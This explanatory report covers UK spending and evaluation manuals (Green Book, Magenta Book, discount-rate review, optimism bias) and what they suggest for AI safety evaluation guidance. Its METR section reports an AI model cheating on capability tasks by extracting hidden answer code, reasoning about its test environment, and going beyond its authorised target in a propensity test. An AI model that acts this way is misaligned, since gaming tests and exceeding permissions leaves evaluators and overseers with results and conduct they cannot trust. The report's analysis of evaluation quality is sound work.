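# Government methodology guidance and the quality of AI safety evaluations

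## What methodological guidance is and how it gets its force

Methodological guidance is an official document that explains how to carry out a kind of analysis without dictating its conclusions. For decades, governments have published manuals for weighing the costs and benefits of a railway, finding out whether a job-training scheme worked, checking a forecasting model and producing an unemployment figure. Since 2025 they have begun to publish similar documents on testing AI models. Like the older manuals, these documents lack the force of law, so governments need another way to get analysts to follow them.

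The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual on public spending, covers appraisal, which means assessing the costs, benefits and risks of options before a decision. It does not set objectives "or make policy decisions", so officials compare the options and ministers choose between them.

Guidance in this sense differs from a law, because an analyst who ignores a manual may lose an argument or a budget but commits no offence. It is also less exact than a technical standard. An inspector can pass or fail an electrical plug against its standard, but the Green Book calls for effort in proportion to a proposal's "scale, cost, complexity and risk", which two competent teams could read differently. Guidance also differs from a decision rule, which turns a result into an action. Examples of decision rules are "Fund every project whose benefits are worth more than twice its costs" and a company's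 commitment to hold back an AI model that reaches some level of capability. UK officials calculate a benefit-cost ratio (the present value of benefits divided by the present value of costs), but the government does not choose projects on that ratio alone.

Choices about method can also affect decisions, though. Analysts reduce future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage, called the discount rate, and whoever sets that rate in a manual makes every project with distant benefits look better or worse. People with a stake in the outcome therefore have good reason to care about manuals.

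### Policy evaluation and model evaluation

"Evaluation" has two meanings in this area. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026) defines policy evaluation as "the systematic assessment of a government policy's design, implementation and outcomes". A process evaluation examines whether officials are delivering a policy as intended, an impact evaluation examines what the policy changed, and a value-for-money evaluation compares its benefits with its costs. A model evaluation tests what an AI model or system can do or tends to do.

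Model evaluation and policy evaluation both apply when a government uses AI. If a department gives its staff a language model that summarises long documents, a model evaluation would check whether the summaries are accurate. A policy evaluation might give the tool to a random half of the staff and compare their work with the other half's. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) separates the two by excluding the testing of AI systems against technical benchmarks. *Bringing implementation science to AI*, by the research organisation IDinsight, describes a framework from three development organisations that puts both in one sequence: how well the model performs, whether people can use the product, whether it changes their behaviour, and whether lives improve at scale. A good result at one stage does not guarantee a good result at the next.

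An AI safety evaluation is a model evaluation meant to inform a judgement about serious harm. Unlike most policy evaluators, AI safety evaluators have few outcomes to study, because much of the harm has not happened, so they have to rely on tests instead.

### Routes from document to practice

Guidance gets its force most directly through spending rules, such as the requirement that UK departments follow the Green Book when they propose significant public spending. Scrutiny works more slowly. Departments need evidence that their policies work when bodies such as the National Audit Office or the Regulatory Policy Committee challenge them, and auditors can use the published manual as a standard for judging that evidence. Analysts who expect an audit therefore have reason to follow the manual in advance. A regulator can also publicly mark compliance, as the UK's statistics regulator does when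 it awards a badge to official statistics or takes one away.

Legislators can give guidance some legal force by referring to it in statute. Under the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in effect since January 2026, a company can escape liability for a violation that it discovers through an internal review process if, among other conditions, it "substantially complies" with the latest generative AI risk profile from NIST, the US standards institute, or with another recognised framework. Penalties for a violation that a court finds uncurable run from $80,000 to $200,000, so following a voluntary document can save a company money. Because the statute refers to the latest version of the profile rather than a dated edition, NIST can change what protects a defendant in Texas by revising it, without a vote by the state's legislature. The European Union's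 code of practice for general-purpose AI is also tied to law, through the AI Act.

Courts also use guidance. American judges consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the judiciary's research office and the National Academies produce together. As Eos explains in *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*, judges have to decide whether scientific evidence is admissible, even though they are not always scientists.

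Many analysts encounter a manual only through a course or a form. Everyone in the UK government who develops, reviews or approves spending proposals must obtain training and accreditation, and the Evaluation Task Force, a government unit that promotes policy evaluation, lists an Evaluation Academy among its achievements. In AI testing, software can serve as a template. The testing frameworks Inspect and Moonshot come with many public benchmarks, and an evaluator short of time will probably start with those.

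People also copy guidance simply because it exists and copying takes little effort. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) on a NIST draft of voluntary practices without being ordered to. Whoever copies a text also copies its mistakes and gaps. Because nobody has to check whether those who copy guidance follow it, wide adoption by this route is weak evidence that practice has changed.

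### An AI safety evaluation from question to claim

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI has since released stronger models, but the case is useful because METR reported what went wrong as well as its conclusions.

The question was whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, an ability nobody can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a paper on validity in AI testing, calls such an abstract concept a "construct" and calls something a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook algebra questions, a "criterion". As a measurable stand-in, METR uses the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the model should succeed half the time.

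The procedure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which uses over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to do them as fast as they could, and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.

The next step is elicitation. Testers adjust prompts, tools and settings so that the score reflects what the model can do rather than a badly configured set-up. METR does this on a small development set and then moves to a separate, larger test set. Tuning on the items that produce the final score would inflate it. The Network counts such tuning among the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation, and suggests as a starting point that evaluators tune on 70 to 80% of the items and hold back the rest.

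METR then runs the model six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, as do people, and human reviewers settle the scores. Last, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its usual form, the probability of success on a task that takes a human t hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is exactly one half.

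The scoring step failed when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result then depended on how METR treated runs that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
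| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR had warned in May that its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and it declined to treat any of these figures as robust. It still said it did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research and development, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. That judgement may well have been right, but METR's own test did not establish it. METR based it on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

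OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR reported that their review changed none of its conclusions, and cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 later in the year, Anthropic could also review and edit the text. METR again hedged its claim, saying it was "uncertain" but thought full automation unlikely.

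The value of such results depends on two kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its users think it measures. A model that finds the answer key scores well without the ability being tested, so the cheating was primarily a failure of construct validity and only secondarily a statistical problem. External validity is whether a result holds outside the test conditions. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier work. Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment.

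METR's time horizon comes from agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a code editor. An automated benchmark is usually simpler, with a fixed set of questions and a program or another model to grade the answers. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In one that OpenAI describes in *GPT-6 Astra*, the tasks were difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways around a model's safeguards.

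Official guidance covers these kinds unevenly. NIST confined its draft to automated benchmarks, and conceded in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The Network also kept to automated tests and left out the interpretation of results, which was where the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol became hard. Its members agree that evaluators should state their objectives in advance and report uncertainty. A large gap for safety work remains because, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* by UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, they have not settled whether a test should start from a risk model (a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm).

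### Capture, fossilisation and living guidance

Capture occurs when a decision to change guidance, or to block a change, follows a party's interest rather than the evidence. Showing capture requires identifying a specific decision, a party that pressed for it and stood to gain, and a mismatch between the decision and the evidence at the time. Lobbying alone is not capture, because an interested party can be right.

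From what has been reported, the recent removal of a climate science chapter from the American judges' manual looks like capture. The manual's latest edition was the first to include such a chapter. On 29 January 2026, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research office, to withdraw it. On 6 February the centre's director replied in a single sentence that the centre "has omitted" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). It is clear what changed and who pressed for the change. A one-sentence letter is unlikely to have included a scientific reason, and the chapter's authors answered that outside scientists and judges had reviewed it to the same standard as the rest of the manual, as Scientific American reported in *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter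 from judges' manual* (2026).

The National Academy of Sciences later removed the chapter from its website, a decision that is harder to classify. Critics had called the chapter biased against fossil fuel companies. The academy announced an independent review, which it said concerned its procedures, "not … the validity of climate science". If the review found that somebody had slanted the text, the original chapter might itself be a case of capture.

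Fossilisation occurs when guidance stays in force after the evidence or technology it rests on has changed. Showing this requires a date by which better evidence was available and proof that the old text was still in force some time later. Age is not enough, because an old method may still be the best one. A case counts as fossilisation if nobody did the work of revising the guidance, but as capture if an interested party delayed the revision.

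Rapid progress in AI leaves little time to revise guidance. METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025 and warned fourteen months later that even an enlarged set of tasks could not reliably measure the longest horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". An official guide that had recommended the 2025 tasks by name would have needed correction within about a year.

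Living guidance is guidance with a standing process, an owner and a timetable for revising its parts as evidence changes. Guidance can be called living without having all of these. The Center for Global Development, for example, describes a playbook for evaluating AI tools as "a living document, updated as new practices emerge", but this description sets no date for revision. Scheduled revisions help keep guidance from going out of date, but they could also make capture easier, because each one gives interested parties another chance to influence the guidance.

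The questions for AI are whether a regularly revised guide could raise the quality of safety evaluations, and how interested parties might capture such a guide or its owner might let it go out of date. The AI documents are too new to have much of a record, so most of the evidence has to come from older manuals on spending, policy evaluation, modelling, statistics, regulation and chemical testing.

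## The Green Book: guidance on appraising public spending

The UK Treasury writes the Green Book and also approves much of the spending that officials appraise with it, which gives the Treasury more influence over its readers than most writers of guidance have. Even so, two reviews five years apart found many of the same faults in how officials use the book, which suggests that a manual's wording alone is not enough to change practice.

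*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) traces the book's discount rate to the early 1970s, when the Treasury worried that nationalised industries were earning lower returns than private companies. Until 2003 the Treasury based the rate on what money would have earned in the private sector. It then switched to a rate that reflects how society weighs present benefits against future ones, as HM Treasury explains in its terms of reference for the 2026 review of the rate. That year it also began using lower rates for the distant future, and many other governments followed. The update log on HM Treasury's web page *The Green Book* (2013) lists new editions in 2018, 2020, 2022 and February 2026.

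### The five-case business case

Officials who want money for a project write a business case, a document that gives ministers and other decision makers the information they need. The Treasury's Five Case Model divides it into five parts. For a new railway station, the parts would cover the following.

| Case | What officials have to show |
|---|---|
| Strategic | Why the government should act, and what the station should achieve |
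| Economic | Which option offers the best value for money |
| Commercial | How the government will buy the work, and who will bear which risks |
| Financial | Whether the public bodies involved can afford it |
| Management | How they will run the project and monitor its results |

The Green Book deals mainly with the strategic and economic cases. Officials set objectives, draw up a long list of ways to meet them and drop the options that would fail. They then analyse a shortlist in detail. The shortlist always includes continuing with current arrangements, as a benchmark for the other options. A project's business case goes through three versions: an outline that makes the case for change, a second version that analyses the options in detail, and a full case after procurement.

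The Treasury controls the money, so a department that wants approval for a large project has to send it a business case in this form. Bodies that the Treasury does not directly control also use the Green Book. According to the UK government, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it, many English councils require it in their own rules, and charities may have to follow it when they bid for central government funds.

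The Treasury says the Green Book is neither a test that a proposal must pass nor "an algorithm or a formula for making decisions". Applicants may see it differently, because when a funder publishes a method that produces a number, they have a strong reason to make that number as high as they can.

### Present value and the benefit-cost ratio

That number is usually the benefit-cost ratio (BCR). To calculate it, analysts first remove the effect of general inflation and then convert each future cost and benefit into its present value, the amount it is worth today. For a stream of yearly amounts X, the formula is

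PV = Σ X_t / (1 + r)^t

where t is the number of years from now, r is the discount rate and Σ means adding up all the years. The ratio is then

BCR = PV of benefits / PV of costs

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* includes a table of discount factors, so analysts can multiply each year's costs and benefits by the factor for that year without calculating the factors themselves.

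Suppose a project costs £100 million now and brings benefits of £8 million a year for 30 years, starting in a year. Without discounting, the benefits add up to £240 million. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the first £8 million is worth £7.7 million today and the last is worth £2.9 million. The discounted benefits add up to £147 million. The cost is incurred now, so it isn't discounted, and the BCR is 1.47. Subtracting the cost instead of dividing by it gives the project's net present social value, £47 million.

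At 3.0% the last payment is worth £3.3 million and the total rises to £157 million, which gives a BCR of 1.57. A department that refused to fund anything below 1.5 would therefore reject the project at the first rate and accept the same project at the second.

The choice of rate matters more when the benefits last longer. The Treasury's standard appraisal period for infrastructure is 60 years. If the £8 million a year continued for that long, the BCR would be 2.03 under the rates in force until October 2026, which fell from 3.5% to 3.0% after year 30. It would be 2.26 under the rates Freeman and Groom proposed, which fall from 3.0% to 2.5% at the same point.

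### Optimism bias

Both calculations assume that the project will cost £100 million. But the Treasury requires analysts to raise their estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefits, citing the "proven tendency for appraisals to be over-optimistic about key assumptions". Raising the cost in the example by 40% reduces the BCR from 1.47 to 1.05 at the old discount rate, and from 1.57 to 1.12 at the new one. This changes the BCR far more than the half-point change in the discount rate that ministers focused on in 2026.

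The Treasury took its standard percentages from a study it commissioned in 2002 from Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy. Mott MacDonald examined 50 large public projects from the previous two decades, each costing more than £40 million in 2001 prices, and compared the estimates with the results. The Treasury turned the findings into a range for each type of project.

| Type of project | Uplift to capital cost | Uplift to duration |
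|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
| Equipment and development | 10–200% | 10–54% |

Analysts start with the uplift at the top of the range and reduce it as the project team deals with the usual causes of overruns, such as a vague specification. This gives the team a reason to manage risks early, but it also leaves a lot to judgement. In the example, the benefits no longer cover the costs once the uplift passes 47%, so the project fails at the top of the range for a non-standard building and passes comfortably at the bottom. The percentages also come from a small sample of fifty projects spread over several types, so some are based on only a handful.

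It is hard to tell whether forecasts have improved since 2002. An uplift corrects an estimate without improving the estimator's skill, so a project can come in on its adjusted budget even if the original forecast was poor. The government also published very few business cases before 2025, so outsiders usually could not compare original estimates with final costs. The Treasury expects that publishing more of them will provide better evidence for future estimates. It kept the adjustment in the 2026 edition, so it evidently thinks officials are still too optimistic.

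### The reviews of 2020 and 2025

The Treasury reviewed the Green Book in 2020, when the government of the day wanted to "level up" poorer regions, and again in 2025, under a new government that also wanted to spread investment. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) summarises the findings of both reviews. In 2020 the Treasury found no evidence of bias in the method, but concluded that how officials carried out appraisals was likely to undermine the government's regional aims. Many proposals had a weak strategic case because officials had calculated a project's benefits without properly explaining what it was for. Decisions were also "heavily reliant" on benefit-cost ratios (BCRs).

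The Treasury responded by strengthening the Green Book's guidance on objectives, requiring business cases to analyse the effects on different places, and adding an annex on transformational change, meaning investment that alters how an area's economy works instead of improving it at the margin. It also made clear that a BCR was not enough to show value for money, and that an option that failed to meet its objectives could not be good value, whatever its BCR.

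Five years later, the people the Treasury consulted were still complaining about weak strategic cases and too much attention to BCRs. Their main objection was that some funders would only support projects with a BCR above a set value, such as 1.0 or 2.0. The Green Book had never set such a threshold, but applicants who thought there was one spent their time looking for more benefits they could price, at the expense of those they could not. A guide to AI safety evaluation could have the same problem if developers or regulators turned a test score into a pass mark that its authors never intended.

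The guidance had also grown too long for many of its users. The Green Book was 148 pages long, the two guides to writing business cases were more than 100 pages each, and the supplementary guidance ran to thousands. Central departments have staff to read it, but few councils do. In a 2018 survey, only 18% of local authorities reported having a dedicated data and analytics team. In a 2021 survey, about 80% said they used outside help for transport modelling and economic appraisal. Councils that pay consultants to write their business cases learn little about writing them.

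The complaint that attracted most attention was regional bias. Many of the critics were mayors, councils and other regional bodies that compete for public money. They argued that BCRs are higher in London and the south-east of England because more people live there and land is worth more, so a government that favours high ratios will keep investing in places that are already rich. They also argued that the discount rate was unfair to long-term schemes in poorer areas, and that appraising projects one at a time left out the value they can add to each other, as new housing and a new railway line can.

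The Treasury replied that analysts use the same values across the country for time saved, £16 an hour for commuting and £7 an hour for leisure trips. It added that high property prices do not automatically favour a project. Analysts count the rise in the value of land when its use changes, and land in an expensive area may already have a valuable use, so a derelict site in a cheaper town can gain more. The Treasury found no conclusive evidence that the method was biased towards any region, or that BCRs were systematically higher in London and the south-east.

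That reply deals with only part of the complaint. If every commuter's hour is worth £16, a line that saves time for 50,000 people still scores better than one that saves 10,000 people the same amount of time each, and lines in crowded cities carry more passengers. This isn't necessarily a bias, since the first line helps more people. Whether the government should build the second line anyway depends on how much it wants to narrow the gap between regions, and the Treasury leaves that decision to ministers.

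The finding of "no conclusive evidence" is also weaker than it sounds, because the Treasury was reviewing its own manual and conceded that, with so few business cases published, it could not easily show that BCRs were unbiased or that any bias had no effect on spending. The two reviews do establish that the Treasury rewrote the Green Book in 2020 and still found the same habits in 2025.

### The 2026 edition and what it left undone

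The February 2026 edition is more than 40% shorter than the previous one. The Treasury cut repetition and moved most of the annexes into the main text. It also dropped "evaluation" from the subtitle, leaving that subject to the companion Magenta Book.

The Treasury also rewrote its advice on benefit-cost ratios. Officials should not reject a proposal just because its ratio is below some threshold, and a proposal with a ratio under 1 may still be good value if it has large benefits that cannot be given a monetary value, such as a lower risk to national security. They may use the ratio to compare different ways of meeting the same objective, but not to rank proposals with different objectives, such as a hospital and a railway. A new summary table shows ministers the costs, benefits, risks and effects on different groups side by side.

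In June 2026 the Treasury reported its progress in a document also titled *Green Book Review 2025* (2026). The Treasury had merged the two business case guides into one less than half as long, and published short worked examples of discounting, BCRs and optimism bias. Early feedback suggested that officials found the new Green Book much easier to use, though the Treasury gave no figures.

Two promised pieces of guidance were still missing. One was on how much detail a business case needs for a project of a given size, which small councils most need to know. The other was on transformational change, a gap in the guidance that the Treasury had already tried to fill in 2020. Reform of the training programme had also made little progress.

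Since June 2025, departments have had to publish a business case for each of the government's major projects within four months of Treasury approval. A year later, five departments had published 14 between them. Some departments had left out cases they should have published, and others had published none. A minister was going to write to them, and the Treasury had added the requirement to its annual assessment of departments' finances. Although the Treasury controls budgets, it could not get every department to publish documents that already existed. In the same report, it accepted that new guidance "does not change the way decisions are made on its own".

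### The discount rate

The Treasury left the most technical complaint to outsiders. In December 2025 it appointed two academics, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to review the discount rate. The Treasury builds the rate from the Ramsey rule, a formula from welfare economics, with an addition for risk:

r = δ + μg + L

In this formula, δ is people's preference for having a benefit sooner, L is an allowance for risk, g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Growth raises the rate because people in 30 years will probably be better off, so an extra pound will matter less to them. The Treasury's values were 0.5% for δ, 1% for L, 2% for g and 1 for μ, which give a rate of 3.5%.

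Freeman and Groom found that the growth figure was out of date. It was the average for 1949 to 1999, so it excluded the 2008 financial crisis and the slow growth that followed. They recommended 1.5%, which is close to official long-term forecasts and to actual growth over the past 50 years. That change alone lowers the rate given by the old formula to 3.0%.

Their own calculation of 3.0% was less direct. They also raised μ to 1.25, which cancels most of the effect of lower growth. They then subtracted 0.5% for rare disasters such as very deep recessions, reasoning that a society that might suffer one has more reason to save. The result was 1.875% before any allowance for project risk. They compared this with a survey, international guidelines and the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which ranged from 1.7% to 2.2%, and settled on 2%. Adding 1% for risk gives 3.0%.

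The allowance for risk is the least certain part. Freeman and Groom's welfare model supported 0.5%, while evidence from financial markets pointed to 1.9%. Added to 2%, those figures would give discount rates of 2.5% and 3.9%, the second of which is higher than the rate critics had objected to. Freeman and Groom chose 1% because the survey answers were close to it and most comparable foreign guidance fell between 0% and 2%. Their evidence makes the resulting 3.0% rate reasonable, but it would also have supported a somewhat different one.

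They made several other recommendations:

- The Treasury should use 1.5% for projects that pay off mainly in a disaster, such as preparations for a pandemic.
- It should not set different rates for different regions. If ministers want to favour poorer places, analysts should give more weight to benefits that go to people on low incomes.
- For the largest transformational projects, analysts should study the effects on welfare directly instead of relying on a standard rate.
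- The Treasury should review the figures at least every five years, and sooner if growth forecasts change materially.

The Treasury announced the cut to 3% on 4 September 2026 as part of plans to increase investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the Budget on 28 October, and the Treasury amended the Green Book the same day. The University of York (2026), Freeman's employer, reported that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and committed to a review every five years.

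The growth figure meets this report's definition of fossilisation. Freeman, Groom and a third economist, Michael Spackman, reviewed discounting for the Treasury in 2018, a decade after the financial crisis, but the 2% figure stayed in force for another eight years. The harm from the delay is less clear, because the old value of μ was probably too low, which would have partly offset the overly high growth figure. Scheduled checks of both values could have caught either error, and the Treasury now has a timetable for them.

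### Correction or capture

Interested parties pressed hard for the changes of 2025 and 2026. The Treasury began its 2025 review after complaints from local and regional authorities, and confined it to whether appraisal was fair to places outside London and the south-east. A panel of outside advisers scrutinised the findings, and all three regional authorities on it were from the north of England. One was Greater Manchester, whose mayor at the time, Andy Burnham, became prime minister before the Treasury amended the Green Book in October 2026. This would amount to capture only if the changes also went against the evidence.

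The new discount rate was a correction that also suited the people who had asked for it. The Treasury's brief leaned towards a lower rate, since its aim was to make sure that the rate was "not undervaluing the long-term benefits" of proposals, and ministers presented the cut as a way to increase investment. But the reviewers published their reasoning, and they rejected regional discount rates, which would have suited the critics better than a lower rate for everyone. A lower rate also doesn't enlarge the budget. It makes long-lasting projects look better relative to short-lived ones everywhere, including in London. The change was far calmer than the American dispute over discount rates.

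The new advice on BCRs is also logically correct, because a ratio that leaves out some of the benefits cannot show whether a project is worth having. Its effect will depend on who uses it. A minister who wants a project with a poor ratio can now point to benefits that nobody has priced, and an auditor will find that harder to challenge than a number. The Treasury says in its progress report that proposals with low ratios should face rigorous scrutiny, but it also names Northern Powerhouse Rail, a major scheme in the north of England, as an investment that the new approach would "actively shape". If ministers approve such schemes without publishing the case for the unpriced benefits, the new advice will be a weaker rule than the crude thresholds that critics wanted to replace.

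Place-based business cases, in which officials appraise a package of projects for one area together, come closest to capture. A housing scheme, for example, gets credit for making a new station more useful. The economic argument is sound, but two reviews had failed to show that the existing method was biased against any region. HM Treasury's *PM puts communities first in government investment rules shake up* (2026) reports that when Burnham confirmed on 22 October that the approach would go into the guidance, he nevertheless blamed "outdated rules" for letting communities down for years. He made the announcement alongside a meeting with England's mayors, whose regions stand to gain. The Treasury had chosen Liverpool, Birmingham, Plymouth and Port Talbot to try out the approach only a year earlier. That was enough time to find out whether officials can write such a business case, but too little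 to find out whether the projects make an area richer.

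## The Magenta Book: guidance on evaluating policies, including government use of AI

Officials use the Green Book to predict a policy's effects and the Magenta Book to find out what happened. Evaluation is easy to neglect because the money has been spent by the time there are results. Few of the government's largest projects had a sound evaluation plan until a central unit began asking to see one.

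### What evaluators have to find out

Evaluators begin with a theory of change, which sets out step by step how a policy should lead to its intended results. Suppose the government pays colleges to train unemployed people as electricians. The theory might be that the funding lets colleges run courses, the trainees gain qualifications, and the qualifications lead to better-paid work. Each step depends on assumptions that may be false, such as a local shortage of electricians.

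For this scheme, a process evaluation might examine why people dropped out, an impact evaluation might measure how much more the trainees earned because of the course, and a value-for-money evaluation might assess whether that gain justified the cost. The UK government considers all three necessary to fully understand whether a policy worked.

Impact is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what the trainees would have earned without the course. Evaluators estimate it from a comparison group. If a lottery decides who gets a place, the winners and losers should be alike on average, so a later difference in earnings is probably due to the course. Where a lottery is impossible, evaluators can use a quasi-experimental method such as difference-in-differences. If average pay rises by £3,000 among the trainees and by £1,000 among similar people elsewhere, the estimated effect is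 £2,000. That estimate is right only if pay would have risen by the same amount in both groups without the course.

Evaluators can also use theory-based methods, in which they gather evidence on each step of the theory of change and judge whether the policy contributed to the result. These methods suit policies introduced alongside many other changes, but they don't give a precise estimate of a policy's effect.

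The Magenta Book's general rule is that every policy should be evaluated in proportion to its importance. The book lists only a few cases in which evaluation is mandatory, such as regulations that contain a duty to review them.

### How many major projects had a plan

In 2013 the National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, judged that only 14 of the 34 policy evaluations it examined were good enough to give confidence in the effects they reported. In 2019 the Prime Minister's Implementation Unit found that only 8% of spending on the government's major projects, which include railways, hospitals, weapons and IT systems, had robust plans for impact evaluation. The National Audit Office repeated that figure in a critical report in 2021.

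The Treasury and the Cabinet Office set up the Evaluation Task Force that same year. The task force later reviewed the major projects again, and Moore (2025) presented the results on its behalf, with figures for each round.

| Review | Projects in the portfolio | Projects with a robust plan | Share of total cost with a robust plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 108 | 8% | 8% (£35bn of £432bn) |
| 2023 | 244 | 22% | 41% (£332bn of £805bn) |
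| 2024 | 227 | 30% | 44% (£364bn of £834bn) |
| 2025 (final) | 227 | 34% | 45% (£378bn of £834bn) |

The final percentages, from the Evaluation Task Force's *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025), mean that about 77 of the 227 projects had a robust plan, 67 had a weaker one, and the other 83 had shown the task force no plan.

The improvement since 2019 is probably smaller than the table suggests. The 2019 review did not count theory-based designs as robust, but the later reviews counted good ones. After 2023, the task force also reviewed only projects that had failed the first check or had joined the portfolio since, so a plan that passed in 2023 kept its rating even if it had become worse. The share of projects with any plan is a safer comparison because it doesn't depend on what counts as robust. Markson (2025), in *Departments getting better at evaluating major projects*,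 reported that this share rose from 29% in 2019 to 63%.

The task force also counted plans, some at an early stage, rather than finished studies. Reviewers rated the plans of 68% of infrastructure projects as robust, compared with 23% of IT projects and one of the 44 military projects. In interviews, some project teams said senior staff saw evaluation as a "luxury". Others had left the planning so late that they could no longer collect the data they needed.

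### What moved the figures

The manual probably contributed little to the rise from 8% to 22%. The government published a new edition in 2020 and set up the task force in 2021. Either could have contributed, as could the wider definition of "robust".

The increase from 22% to 34% is easier to explain, because the government did not revise the main text of the Magenta Book between the two rounds. In spring 2024, senior officials wrote to the people in charge of projects without a robust plan, asked for one, and set a final deadline of December. The task force believes that reviewing the major projects portfolio (GMPP) helped to raise the figures, and one of Moore's slides is headed "Doing the GMPP review in part drove the results". But the Treasury also strengthened the evaluation requirements in its approval guidance in April 2024, so nobody can separate the effect of the letters from that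 of the approval rules.

Both were forms of pressure from the centre of government. The manual was still useful, because the teams writing plans and the people judging them needed a shared idea of what made a plan good. But that idea had been available for years to teams that did not act on it. A team that writes a plan to meet a deadline may also never carry it out.

According to the Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026), every project that needs Treasury approval must now have a robust evaluation plan and enter it in the Evaluation Registry, a public database. Major projects must also publish their evaluation plans as part of their business cases, but departments have been slow to release these business cases.

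Some of the promised pressure has weakened. In 2025 the Treasury was due to add statements on evaluation to the formal reports of accounting officers, the officials who answer to Parliament for each department's spending. A year later the task force marked this action as complete, although it was still planning to "explore whether" it should happen. It also published no new figure for the share of projects with robust plans. Project leaders now report on their own compliance every quarter, but the task force's next full review is not due until March 2028, more than three years after it collected the last plans.

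### The 2026 revision

In May 2026 the government published its first full update of the Magenta Book since 2020. HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) lists six areas of substantial change:

- judging value for money when some benefits have no price;
- "test and learn", in which a team tries part of a policy on a small scale and adapts it before a full study;
- how policy evaluation fits with benefits management, the work project teams do to define and secure the gains they promised;
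- transparency;
- the use of AI by evaluators, who should disclose it and keep humans responsible for interpreting the findings;
- packages of projects in one place, which the Treasury was also adding to the Green Book.

The change with most relevance to AI testing is the new annex on transparency. Its recommendations deal with a familiar problem in statistics. If an analyst tests 20 unrelated outcomes of a policy that does nothing, and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, the probability of at least one false success is

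1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

An analyst who reports only that success can mislead readers without inventing any data.

*Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* (Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink, 2026) recommends that evaluators write down their methods before they collect or analyse data, and store a time-stamped copy. Evaluators should also register every study, calculate in advance how large a sample they need, keep their code and data, and check whether the findings survive other reasonable choices of method. They may depart from the plan if circumstances change, but should record what they changed and why. A fixed plan also protects analysts from managers who want a different method after seeing "unflattering evaluation findings".

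The three academics based this advice on 123 existing documents and interviews with 11 people in government. As their main concession to practicality, they say departments need to publish a plan only where doing so is proportionate. Otherwise, departments can keep the plan in their own files, which still constrains the analysts but leaves outsiders unable to check for changes.

AI safety evaluators face the same temptation. METR had a standard method for counting the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, but a tester without one could have counted them in whichever way produced a convenient time horizon.

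### The annex on AI tools

Before the full revision, the government added an annex on the impact evaluation of AI tools on 17 December 2024, according to the update log reproduced in GovDiff's *The Magenta Book* (2026). Frontier Economics' *Analysing the impact of AI interventions in government* explains that the task force and the Department for Transport commissioned the guidance from Frontier, an economic consultancy.

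The annex starts from the point that AI tools are easier to test than most policies. A department can control who logs in to software, whereas it can't easily give a new road to a random half of drivers. The annex therefore advises evaluators to consider a randomised trial first. They can randomise who gets the tool, when people get it, or who receives training and encouragement to use it. Researchers use the first option in uplift studies, where they compare people with and without the tool, although they may measure a dangerous skill instead of how quickly people write a briefing note.

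If staff already have the tool, evaluators can look for a quasi-experimental comparison, for example between offices that received it early and those that received it late. They may need a theory-based method if the tool arrived with other changes. In one of the annex's four invented examples, a department adds a chatbot to its website two months after redesigning the site. Fewer people then phone the call centre, and the evaluators have to work out how much of the fall is due to the chatbot.

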